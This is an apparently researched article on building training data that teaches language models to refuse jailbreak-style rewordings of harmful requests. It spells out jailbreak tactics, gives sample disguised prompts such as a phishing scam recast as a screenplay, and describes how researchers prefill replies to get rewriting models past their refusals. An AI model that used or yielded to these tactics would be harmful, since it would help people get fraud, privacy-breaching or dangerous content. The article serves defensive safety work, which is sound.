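# Rewriting harmful requests as jailbreaks to train language models to refuse

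## Refusal training and why rewording defeats it

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. After pretraining alone, it will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers of chat models therefore add refusal training, in which they fine-tune the model (train it further) on a much smaller set of chosen examples to teach it to decline harmful requests. This works well when the harm is explicit, but much less well when someone rewords the request as a film scene or claims to have official permission to ask.

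One remedy is to put the rewordings into the training data. Developers take plainly harmful requests (direct requests), have a language model rewrite each one in the style of real jailbreaks, and train on the rewrites with a refusal as the answer. Each rewrite, or jailbreak-style variant, asks for the same thing but adds an excuse for the harm. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair. The direct request asks for the script of a phishing scam. The jailbreak-style variant asks for a screenplay scene, supposedly for a film festival, in which a scammer persuades a victim to reveal their bank details, and a fraudster could use a good answer to either request.

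### How a chat model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with a reference answer, here a refusal, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. For a request x and a reference answer made of tokens (word fragments) y₁ … yₙ, training pushes down the quantity

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each next token of the refusal.

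The training examples must include answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), three of five models trained only on refusals were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two were by step 30. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes the usual precaution of balancing unsafe prompts with safe ones. The unsafe prompts came from several public collections, some of them chosen for common jailbreak techniques.

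Preference training often follows. It takes a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse one to the better one. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, ran both stages on several open models, using harmful and harmless requests in dozens of languages. On the chat version of Apertus-8B, supervised fine-tuning cut harmful answers from 10.3% to 3.0% of harmful requests but raised refusals of harmless ones from 10.3% to 13.4%. Preference training then lowered the two figures to 1.4% and 6.3%. On Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4%, and preference training lowered them only to 19.8%.

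Reinforcement learning needs no reference answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring program rates each, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, a public dataset of direct and jailbreak-style requests from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). It dropped every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, because training can't favor one answer over another when their scores are equal.

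The choice among such methods affects more than the refusal rate. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and preference training on three models of eight or nine billion parameters, and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method achieved all three of their aims, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

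Traditional refusal training also has a weakness that comes before the choice of algorithm. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the training treats safety as a yes-or-no decision about the prompt. They gave OpenAI's o3 two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics, both asking for the same figures. The model refused the version that sounded like a plot and answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise.

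### Measuring jailbreaks and refusals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model was trained to refuse. The modification may use one or more tactics. Each tactic is a single way of disguising the request, such as a role, a fictional frame or a claimed authorisation.

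A judge, sometimes a person but mostly a language model or classifier, then determines whether the attack worked by labelling the answer as harmful, harmless or a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P) that equals 1 if the response R succeeds as an answer to P and 0 if it does not. Because P is the original request, an attack fails if it produces a screenplay scene that satisfies the disguised prompt but contains nothing usable for fraud.

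Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Testers measure the opposite error, over-refusal, as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The usual test sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of prompts that sound risky but are harmless in context (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026). *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, reports the fraction of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that a judge model labels as refused.

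Suppose a tester sends a model 200 jailbreak-style variants and 250 harmless prompts. The judge finds that the model gave harmful answers to 30 of the variants and refused 20 of the harmless prompts. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the over-refusal rate is 20/250, or 8%. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refused everything would score 0% on attack success but 100% on over-refusal.

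Real models fall near both ends. Neuwinger and colleagues put both harmful and harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. The wrapped harmless requests are harmless look-alikes, prompts that have the form of a jailbreak but ask for nothing harmful. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the wrapped harmful requests but refused 56% of the look-alikes. Apertus-8B refused only 5.3% of the look-alikes but gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the wrapped harmful requests.

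Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons why attack success rates from different papers often cannot be compared. One is that papers allow different numbers of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 5% chance per try becomes 64% over 20 tries. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 160 undisguised requests from the old Llama 2 7B chat model, with the sampling set to be very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. That rate is similar to those of elaborate jailbreaks, though many of the requests were not clearly harmful.

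The other reason is judge error. If a judge catches a fraction TPR of truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the rest, a true success rate α shows up on average as

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

A judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones would measure the true 15% success rate in the example as 22%. If a defence then cut the true rate to 2%, the measured rate would be about 12%. The defence would seem to have stopped only about half of the previously successful attacks, when it had stopped nearly seven in eight.

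### Two explanations from 2023

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on models that included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' own safety testing. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. One combination of tactics raised these rates to 94% for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. Although the models are long obsolete, the study's two proposed explanations for why jailbreaks work still matter here, because they imply different answers about how much training on rewritten requests can be expected to achieve.

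They call one cause of failure competing objectives. Training has rewarded the model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and being safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Their simplest example asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, so instruction-following training favours obeying it. After that opening, a refusal would be a very odd continuation compared with the pretraining text. With GPT-4, the tactic worked on 22% of the requests, but on 6% when they replaced the opening with a plain "Hello!", so much of the effect depended on the specific words.

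The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, and a version of the attack that also asked for an encoded reply succeeded on 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand the prompts, which protected it. On this account, a more capable model can be easier to attack unless its safety training broadens along with its abilities.

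Both accounts predict that a reworded request gets through. Under competing objectives, the model may well detect that the request is harmful, but the role or format makes it more inclined to comply than to refuse. Under mismatched generalisation, the new wording differs too much from the training examples to trigger a refusal. The film-festival request plausibly works partly through each mechanism.

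If rewording works because the training data doesn't cover some forms of request, the obvious remedy is to add those forms, and rewriting requests as jailbreaks is an easy way to do that. If it works because the model's objectives compete, more data may not be enough. Wei and colleagues argued that the fault then lies in what training optimises, and that neither scale nor a bigger dataset would remove it.

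Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including ones that worked on GPT-4. So targeted training can work even against a tactic that exploits competing objectives. But Claude also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-play prompts, and an attacker who could try 28 methods in turn got an answer to all 32 requests.

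Later work suggests that refusal training leaves many small gaps in coverage rather than a few large ones. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and several made particular models safer. Yet of the requests that a model handled safely in the original form, 5% to 13% got a harmful answer in at least one other form. Repeating the original wording five times never produced such a change in the two models checked, so chance variation between runs does not explain it. Among harmless prompts, 6% to 18% drew a refusal only after rewording.

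That symmetry suggests that refusal depends partly on phrasing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this by showing that safety-trained models refused even the harmless fragments of their harmful training requests, such as an appeal for help, and refused them less often as the wording moved further from the original.

### Rewording as data augmentation

Image researchers faced a similar problem long ago. A classifier trained only on photos of upright dogs may fail on a tilted one, so researchers add tilted copies to the training set and keep the label "dog". This is data augmentation, which *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines as enlarging a training set by "label preserving transformations".

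For refusals the label is the verdict: refuse or answer. Write v(x) for the correct verdict on a request x, and let T be a rewriting that leaves the intent of x unchanged. Then

v(T(x)) = v(x).

If the model should refuse the direct request, it should also refuse the variant, so a developer gets a new labelled example without making a new judgment. Han and colleagues accordingly describe jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the prompt's surface form changes the answer although the intent is the same. By the same reasoning, the model should still answer a harmless question that is phrased like a jailbreak.

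This works only if T preserves the intent, and even rotating an image can change its label. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) reports that rotating images by up to 30 degrees can help in most classification tasks, but that large rotations are unsafe for digits because an upside-down 6 is a 9. One can limit the angle of an image rotation, but text changes have no comparable setting, and *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) notes that label-preserving changes to text are hard even to define.

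Wei and colleagues gave their models a mild request for the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. In one rewrite, a novelist asks what her vandal should carry, which is still a request for the tools. In another, she asks for the chapter where the vandal regrets the crime. This version has the same characters and crime but no longer requests the tools, so training a model to refuse it teaches the model to refuse fiction.

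The comparison with photographs also makes the method look better than it is. People who write jailbreaks search for wordings that work and drop the ones that fail, whereas nobody tilts a camera to fool a classifier. No training set can hold every wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, got past many models' refusals just by putting requests in the past tense. The method therefore works only if a model that has learned to refuse some rewrites also refuses others it has never seen.

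The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect direct requests that the model ought to refuse.
2. Have a language model rewrite each one with one or more jailbreak tactics.
3. Check that each rewrite still asks for the same harmful thing, and discard those that do not.
4. Attach a target answer, usually a refusal.
5. Mix the rewrites with direct requests, harmless look-alikes and ordinary conversations.
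6. Train the model on the mixture.
7. Measure attack success rate on jailbreaks from outside the training set, and over-refusal on harmless prompts.

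## How a direct request is rewritten as a jailbreak

Rewriting a direct request as a jailbreak requires a set of tactics and a model that will apply them. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives an unusually full public account of both, and several later projects reuse its tactics or its data. The researchers, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), collected the tactics from people who were using chatbots for their own purposes and had not been asked to test the models.

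### Mining tactics from chat logs

The researchers took single-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of people's conversations with chatbots, in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply. Many of the flagged prompts were undisguised harmful requests, so the researchers sent them all to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training. They kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer according to a judge, reasoning that a prompt that gets past even light safety training is less likely to be an undisguised request. This left 16,850 prompts.

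Researchers read about 200 jailbreak prompts and defined 35 tactics used in them. GPT-4 then went through the whole set of prompts and extracted the plain request from each one. It also listed the tactics around the request, whether from the 35 or new, and identified the excerpt where each appeared. It found 105,438 instances of tactics. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers compared the definitions numerically and merged those that were close in meaning, which left 5,688 clusters.

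The 35 tactics found by hand fall into a few rough families:

- roles, such as a fictional character or a rival chatbot that has no rules
- settings, such as a story, a game or a detailed professional situation
- justifications, such as a good cause that the answer would supposedly serve
- unusual output formats, such as a play script, a JSON file or a table
- softened or coded wording for the harmful part
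- distractions, such as irrelevant details or arbitrary demands about style
- instructions about refusing, such as a ban on apologies or a ready-made first sentence for the answer

GPT-4 added less obvious jailbreaks, including putting a content warning before the harmful part and presenting the harm as a joke. The jailbreak families cover both of the 2023 explanations for why jailbreaks work. A ready-made first sentence for the model's reply exploits competing objectives, and coded wording exploits mismatched generalisation.

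Real jailbreaks combine many tactics. GPT-4 found an average of 6.3 tactics in each prompt from the logs, compared with 1.8 to 2.1 in 500-prompt samples from each of three older public safety datasets (HH-RLHF, Safety-Tuned Llamas and Safe-RLHF). Each sample contained only 66 to 84 distinct tactics. A model trained mostly on undisguised harmful requests can learn to refuse based on explicit wording. It has few examples to learn from in which the same request is hidden by a role, a story and a required format combined.

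The counts probably overstate the gap somewhat, because the researchers kept only the log prompts that had succeeded against a model and did not select the older data that way. Their list of tactics also includes asking politely, and many ordinary requests are polite.

It is also unclear how close the 5,688 clusters come to a full list. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, for a total of 6,429, so only about 740 seem to occur in both. The small overlap suggests that a third set of chat logs would have added many more, but it could also mean that the clustering often split one tactic into several near-duplicates.

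### Composing tactics into a rewrite

For each direct request, the procedure draws a set of tactics and asks a language model to apply them. In the notation of *WildTeaming at Scale*,

AP ~ M_attack(· | P; T),

where P is the direct request, T is the set of tactics, M_attack is the rewriting model and AP is the resulting variant. The sign ~ means that the variant is a random sample, so the same request and tactics can produce different rewrites.

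To build training data, the researchers drew two to seven tactics per request from the 500 most frequent clusters. They rewrote the requests with GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B, because the two produce different variants even from the same tactics. Two filters then discarded rewrites that were no longer harmful or had gone off topic. The researchers also removed some of the variants with very common openings, such as "Imagine" or "You are a", because a model might have learned to treat those openings as a signal to refuse.

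A list of 500 tactics yields 124,750 possible pairs and more than a million billion groups of seven. A training set can include only a tiny fraction of these combinations.

An experiment on Vicuna-7B, a weak model even then, suggests that extra tactics make the successful attacks more varied. With one random tactic per rewrite, the attacks eventually succeeded on 95.1% of the test requests, and adding tactics did not improve on that. The researchers also measured variety, which is more useful in a training set than another success of the same kind. They checked how often they could find one, two, and up to five clearly different successful attacks on the same request, and averaged the five rates. That average rose from 65.4% with one tactic to 80.5% with four, then levelled off.

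One example from the resulting dataset concerns a patient's privacy. The underlying request is for details of a named woman's therapy sessions over the last six months. It is a mild example, since a chat model has no such records and could only make them up. The rewrite asks for the same details but adds several tactics:

- a setting, in which the sessions belong to a research project on memory recovery
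- a claimed authorisation, in which the woman has agreed to the study
- a role, in which the model is a medical AI whose help is essential
- a justification, in which the answer will help her recover from amnesia
- an output format, in which the model only has to fill in a table whose column headings are already there

None of this changes what the answer would contain. The woman's consent would matter if it were real, but the model can't check it, and a stranger could type the same claim.

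The same procedure turns a harmless prompt into one that looks like a jailbreak but is still harmless. The dataset's example starts with the question of why left-handed people might face bias in certain occupations. The rewrite replaces "left-handed people" with a code word, presents the situation as imaginary, and includes a statement that the model need not follow its earlier rules. Harmful rewrites use the same devices, but the model should answer this one.

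### What WildJailbreak contains

The researchers used this procedure to build WildJailbreak, which has about 262,000 pairs of a prompt and a target answer.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote them, in 13 categories of risk |
| Harmless direct prompts | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote them to sound unsafe or to touch on sensitive subjects |
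| Jailbreak-style variants | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote the direct requests |
| Harmless look-alikes | 78,706 | GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote the harmless direct prompts |

The 13 categories cover malicious uses, harmful language, misinformation and breaches of privacy. For each category, the researchers collected five examples by hand and showed them to GPT-4 as a guide. The dataset averages about 1.7 jailbreak-style variants per direct request.

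The tactics come from people, but language models wrote all the prompts. *WildTeaming at Scale* acknowledges that the variants do not fully resemble what real users write and may carry over the style of those models. Dziri (2024), in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, announced the dataset's release in June 2024, so it lacks any tactics that users have devised since then against newer models.

### Other sources of variants

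Combining mined tactics is one of four common ways to produce variants. The four methods differ in how much work each variant takes and in the range of disguises they can produce.

| Method | Work per variant | Disguises it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrappers | A program pastes the request into a template | Those in the collection |
| Composed tactics | One call to a rewriting model, plus filtering | Combinations of tactics that users have already tried |
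| Revision after each reply | Repeated calls to an attacker, a target and a judge | Whatever currently works on that target |
| Expansion of observed jailbreaks | One call to a rewriting model, after someone has caught an example | Close relatives of the example |

**Fixed wrappers.** *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) assembled 261 wrappers from two public collections of templates and four encodings to create jailbreaks for training and testing classifiers. Except under the encodings, the request stays word for word the same, so there is little risk of losing its intent. The drawback is that putting 1,000 requests in 261 wrappers makes 261,000 prompts but only 261 disguises.

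A small set of jailbreak prompts may be enough for some purposes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) rewrote requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, by adding role-play instructions, putting adversarial text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. This gave 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on how readily the starting model refused.

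Some wrappers no longer work, though. Neuwinger and colleagues used ten wrappers from PyRIT, an open toolkit for attacking models. These raised the average success rate per attempt on the Apertus and Llama models, but brought no clear gain on Olmo or Qwen. Training a model on wrappers that already fail against it probably teaches it little.

**Revision after each reply.** Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, replaced the fixed list with a search. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), runs as a loop:

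1. An attacker model writes a candidate jailbreak for a given request.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the attack worked.
4. If it failed, the attacker sees its own prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new version.

The attacker's instructions are to use a logical appeal, the endorsement of an authority, or role play. The researchers usually ran 30 of these conversations in parallel, with up to three attempts in each, so a request took at most 90 queries to the target.

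PAIR's success rate and the number of queries it needs depend heavily on the target model. Against Vicuna-13B, it succeeded on 88% of 100 requests, averaging ten queries and less than three cents per success. It succeeded on 48% against the GPT-4 of the time, with about 24 queries per success, and on 4% against Llama 2, with 56. It never succeeded against Claude 2. A developer with a well-defended model could therefore use a lot of computation to get very few examples. Each example would at least be a real failure of that model, whereas the composing procedure doesn't check whether the model would already refuse its rewrites.

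Chao and colleagues also tried ten popular human-written templates, which had an average success rate of 3% on GPT-4. Comparing PAIR with this figure makes PAIR look stronger than it is, because 3% is the average for a single template, while PAIR could try up to 90 prompts per request.

The comparison in *WildTeaming at Scale* is more useful for choosing training data. On GPT-4, composed tactics eventually succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench requests and PAIR on 78.6%. But on a measure that averages over finding one to five different successful attacks, composed tactics scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. PAIR's three framings may be part of the reason. The paper introduced the composed-tactics method, so the comparison may be biased toward it, but a search that stops at its first success plausibly finds less variety than random draws from hundreds of tactics.

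Developers can also reuse existing PAIR attacks without running the search. Han and colleagues built their training set from 100 HarmBench requests and the jailbreak variants of those requests in public PAIR datasets. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more resource-intensive approach, in which the attacker improves through reinforcement learning.

**Expanding observed jailbreaks.** A developer who discovers a new jailbreak in use needs more examples of that kind. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) generate them through "jailbreak proliferation". They show Llama-3.1-70B an observed jailbreak and ask it to summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful goal. They made 1,000 attempts for each of six attack strategies, spread evenly over many harmful goals.

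The researchers used the resulting prompts mainly to adapt filters that screen inputs before they reach the model, but the prompts could also be used for refusal training. The method covers one strategy in depth but doesn't address strategies that no one has noticed yet. It also assumes that the developer can detect a successful jailbreak after it happens.

### Getting a model to write jailbreaks

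In any method that uses a rewriting model, the rewriter may decline to write a jailbreak, because it has usually had refusal training itself. Neuwinger and colleagues note that a well-aligned model will probably refuse even to translate a harmful prompt.

Researchers have found several ways around this. Peng and colleagues write the beginning of the rewriter's reply, so that it continues as if it had already agreed. Jailbreaks use a similar first-sentence tactic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had access to a "helpful-only" model at Anthropic, which was not trained to refuse. Outside developers can't normally get such a model from a leading company, so they have to use open models or indirect methods.

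Sharma and colleagues used much the same rewriting process to produce training data for classifiers that guard a model. They translated and paraphrased harmful requests, applied jailbreak techniques to them, and combined these changes. They also gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to devise new attacks. Some of these attacks ran over several turns, and for those the model wrote an outline in one call and filled it in with further calls.

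### Newer pipelines

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) adapted the composing approach to malicious programming requests. They began with 1,821 direct requests in 13 categories, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and compiled 17 jailbreak strategies, partly from WildTeaming. For each request, they gave a language model five randomly chosen strategies, and it wrote up to three variants, for a total of 5,430.

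They then produced another 3,601 examples by having a model split requests into as many as five smaller tasks, asked one after another, so that no single message has to reveal the whole aim. In their example, someone who wants to delete all of a user's files first asks for code that lists folders, then for code that deletes directories. Each turn has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious. Single-message rewrites can't teach a model to judge a series of requests together.

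A feedback loop can also produce harmless prompts that look harmful. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a generator rewrites a prompt to make its risky-sounding parts more prominent, and a safety-trained model tries to answer it. If the model doesn't refuse, the generator makes the prompt sound worse. If the model refuses, a stronger model judges whether the prompt is really harmful. The pipeline keeps the prompt if it is harmless, and otherwise the generator removes the harm. This is similar to PAIR, except that the loop searches for mistaken refusals.

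### Languages other than English

Training data of this kind is much scarcer in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found only a few studies that built multilingual safety data and trained on it. One, from 2024, introduced the first human-annotated collection of adversarial prompts in eight languages.

People produce good data, but slowly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes all its training prompts from XSafety, a set of 2,800 queries that includes six kinds of attack with 200 queries each. The queries were machine-translated to cover ten languages, including English, and professionals proofread the translations twice. The result was 28,000 prompts, roughly a tenth as many as in WildJailbreak.

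Neuwinger and colleagues automated the process with a method that also avoids most of the rewriter's refusals. A model replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled slots. The name of a drug, for instance, becomes a slot for an illicit substance. The remaining template is harmless enough for the model to translate and paraphrase, and the model then fills the slots directly in the new language. Filling the same slots with harmless words produces a matching harmless prompt.

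The seeds were 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix, another Ai2 safety dataset. In each language, each seed has three templates, a main version and two paraphrases, and five sets of harmful words fill each template, giving up to 15 harmful variants. Further paraphrases or fillings added less and less variety. Including the harmless prompts, the dataset has about 1.8 million prompts across 44 languages.

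For some prompts the pipeline also inserts local references. For each language, a model writes a "cultural card" listing relevant groups, institutions and events, and a later step uses an entry where it fits. These localised prompts succeeded about as often as generic ones with the same wording, but often on different requests. Of all the harmful behaviours that the two versions elicited, fewer than half were elicited by both. Safety experts covering 11 of the languages rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.5 for cultural fit, though only one or two people rated each language. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones.

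The effect of translation varied between models. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the English HarmBench requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. Paraphrasing had a more consistent effect, at least on requests that were already disguised. When Neuwinger and colleagues paraphrased WildGuardMix prompts, which often have an elaborate framing, the paraphrases succeeded more often than the main version on all seven models, by up to 3.7 percentage points. Paraphrasing HarmBench's direct requests brought no such increase. A paraphrase can change the disguise of a jailbreak but mostly restates a direct request.

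*IndicSafeEval* (2026) comes closer to rewriting by tactic, although it is a test set and not training data. A model first rewrites a seed question using each of several persuasion techniques, without changing the question's intent. It then uses those rewrites as examples for rewriting the other questions, and the test set includes the results in several languages.

Most of these projects carry prompts or techniques from one language into others. Mining the chat logs of Bengali or Polish speakers, for example, might reveal disguises that have no English counterpart and so would be absent from a translated dataset.

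## Checking that the rewritten request still asks for the same harm

The refusal written for a direct request can be reused for a jailbreak-style variant only if a full answer to the variant would give the user the same harmful result. WildJailbreak depends on this condition because *WildTeaming at Scale* gave each variant the same refusal text that GPT-3.5 had written for the direct request.

A fixed wrapper almost automatically preserves the harm a request asks for, which is why *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* keeps the original labels for wrapped requests. A model that rewrites requests can more easily change what they ask for. WildTeaming's instructions to its rewriting model can also conflict. The model should use as many of the given tactics as possible, but the result must ask for exactly the same harmful information, even if that means changing less.

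### How a rewrite goes wrong

Some rewrites no longer ask for the original harm, like the novelist's chapter about regret in the stop-sign example. One direct request in WildTeaming's attack experiments asks for a script that corrupts a Windows XP computer's hard drive from a USB stick. A sample rewrite asks for a story about playful creatures who live in the computer and prank each other with a new software tool. A model could write that story without any code, so a refusal is the wrong answer to train it on.

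Other rewrites ask for a different harm. In one sample, a request for places to sell elephant ivory without getting caught became a request for places to buy it. The model should still refuse, but the refusal paired with the rewrite may address the wrong request, because WildJailbreak's refusals usually explain the problem and suggest alternatives. A one-line refusal would fit both versions. This mismatch does less damage than refusing a harmless story.

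### WildTeaming's two filters

WildTeaming has one filter for each kind of failure. The low-risk filter is a Llama-2 7B classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained it on about 16,000 prompts. GPT-4 had labelled most of these four times under different instructions, and the researchers kept a label only if all four runs agreed. This produces clean labels but excludes many borderline prompts, and disguised requests are likely to be borderline.

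The off-topic filter uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A variant passes if the model puts a combined probability of at least 0.9 on "implies" and "neither". This test is loose because unrelated texts usually count as "neither". The filter therefore mainly catches contradictions, and a request to buy ivory doesn't necessarily contradict a request to sell it.

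A variant AP has to pass both filters:

keep(AP) = 1[off-topic(AP) = false and low-risk(AP) = false],

where 1[·] equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In the attack experiments, a rejected variant sends the procedure back to draw new tactics and try again. For harmless look-alikes, the researchers used the low-risk filter in reverse and kept only the prompts it labelled as low risk.

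They tested the filters by attacking Vicuna-7B with 41 HarmBench requests:

| Filters | Queries per success | Success rate averaged over finding one to five different attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 83.4% |
| Off-topic only | 2.95 | 83.9% |
| Low-risk only | 2.62 | 85.9% |
| Both | 2.46 | 86.8% |

The plain success rate was 95.1% in all four cases, so the filters mostly reduced the number of attempts. The gain in variety is small given that the test covered only 41 requests.

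These figures measure the quality of the attacks, not of the training labels. They are indirect evidence that the filters work, since a rewrite that no longer asks for the same harm can't elicit the harmful answer and wastes a query. But they don't show what share of the rewrites that pass the filters have lost the original harm. Measuring that would require reading a sample of them next to the direct requests. Training one model on filtered rewrites and another on unfiltered ones would show how much filtering matters, but WildTeaming's main training experiments vary only the type and amount of data.

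The researchers checked the low-risk classifier against human labels, and it was right on 90% of direct prompts and 81% of jailbreak-style ones. Its errors are probably not random, because the classifier is more likely to label a variant harmless and discard it when the harm is better hidden. Those well-hidden requests are probably the ones a model most needs to learn from.

### From filter errors to wrong labels

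Suppose a developer makes 1,000 rewrites and 20% of them, an invented figure, no longer ask for the same harm. Suppose also that the low-risk filter is right 81% of the time, both on rewrites that kept the harm and on those that lost it.

Of the 200 bad rewrites, the filter misses 19%, so 38 get through. Of the 800 good ones, it keeps 648. The training set then has 686 variants, and 38 of them, or 5.5%, teach the model to refuse something harmless. In general, for a drift rate d and a filter accuracy a, the share of wrong labels is

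d(1 − a) / [d(1 − a) + (1 − d)a].

With the same filter, a drift rate of 5% would leave 1.2% of labels wrong, and a drift rate of 40% would leave 13.5% wrong. Raising the filter's accuracy to 90% at the original drift rate would cut the share of wrong labels from 5.5% to 2.7%. If the 5.5% figure applied to WildJailbreak's 82,728 variants, about 4,600 would be mislabeled. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the drift rate before filtering is unknown.

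### Stricter checks of intent

Other projects ask a language model to compare the two requests directly. In *DARWIN* (2026), GPT-4o sees the original goal and the disguised prompt and decides whether the prompt keeps the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets. A shared topic is not enough, and partial or ambiguous cases count as failures. GPT-4o is also told not to fill in missing intent from the original goal, which is sensible because anyone who has just read the direct request will tend to see its harm in the rewrite.

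*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) addresses the same risk with a two-step check. A model first extracts the request from the rewrite, then checks whether it includes the original request. The main nouns and actions have to be there, though similar words can replace them and background details can change. This rule should catch the switch from selling to buying, but it may also reject good variants that rely on code words.

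*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses a much easier test, in which GPT-4o reads a disguised prompt and picks the closest match from a list of 22 harmful requests. It picked the right one about 87% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. So the disguised prompts usually kept the original subject, but a prompt about buying ivory would still match a request about selling it if nothing else on the list mentioned ivory.

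Comparing the two texts numerically takes less work, but the measure has to be chosen carefully. *D-Judge* (2026) compared two automatic checks with human judgments of whether a rewritten answer gave the same amount of actionable information. The check that required each text to imply the other matched human judgments better than a similarity score did, and people also accepted 90% of the rewrites it accepted. But the study tested answers, not requests. A jailbreak-style variant adds a story or a role that the direct request doesn't imply, so that check would probably reject most good variants.

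Intent checks can also be too strict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on a classifier that screens prompts, describes translating harmful prompts into 46 languages. A second model checked that each translation kept the intent. In a trial on Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. The developers turned the intent check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. In Swahili, the translating model refused the task, and its refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt because the filter for refusals searched for English phrases.

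Whether the target model answers a rewritten request doesn't show whether the request still asks for the same harm. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* keeps only the pairs in which the model refuses the plain prompt but answers it inside a jailbreak wrapper. This works well for finding real failures if the wrapper leaves the request intact. If the request were freely rewritten, the same rule would favour harmless rewrites, because a model readily answers them.

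### Judging the answers

The prompt a judge is given matters as much as the judge's accuracy. WildTeaming's judge compares the answer with the direct request, so a full answer to a rewrite that no longer asks for the same harm counts as a failed attack. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, instead show their judges the rewritten prompt, so an answer that helps with some other harm can count as a success. This is reasonable for deciding whether the model misbehaved, but it gives little evidence of whether the rewrite was faithful.

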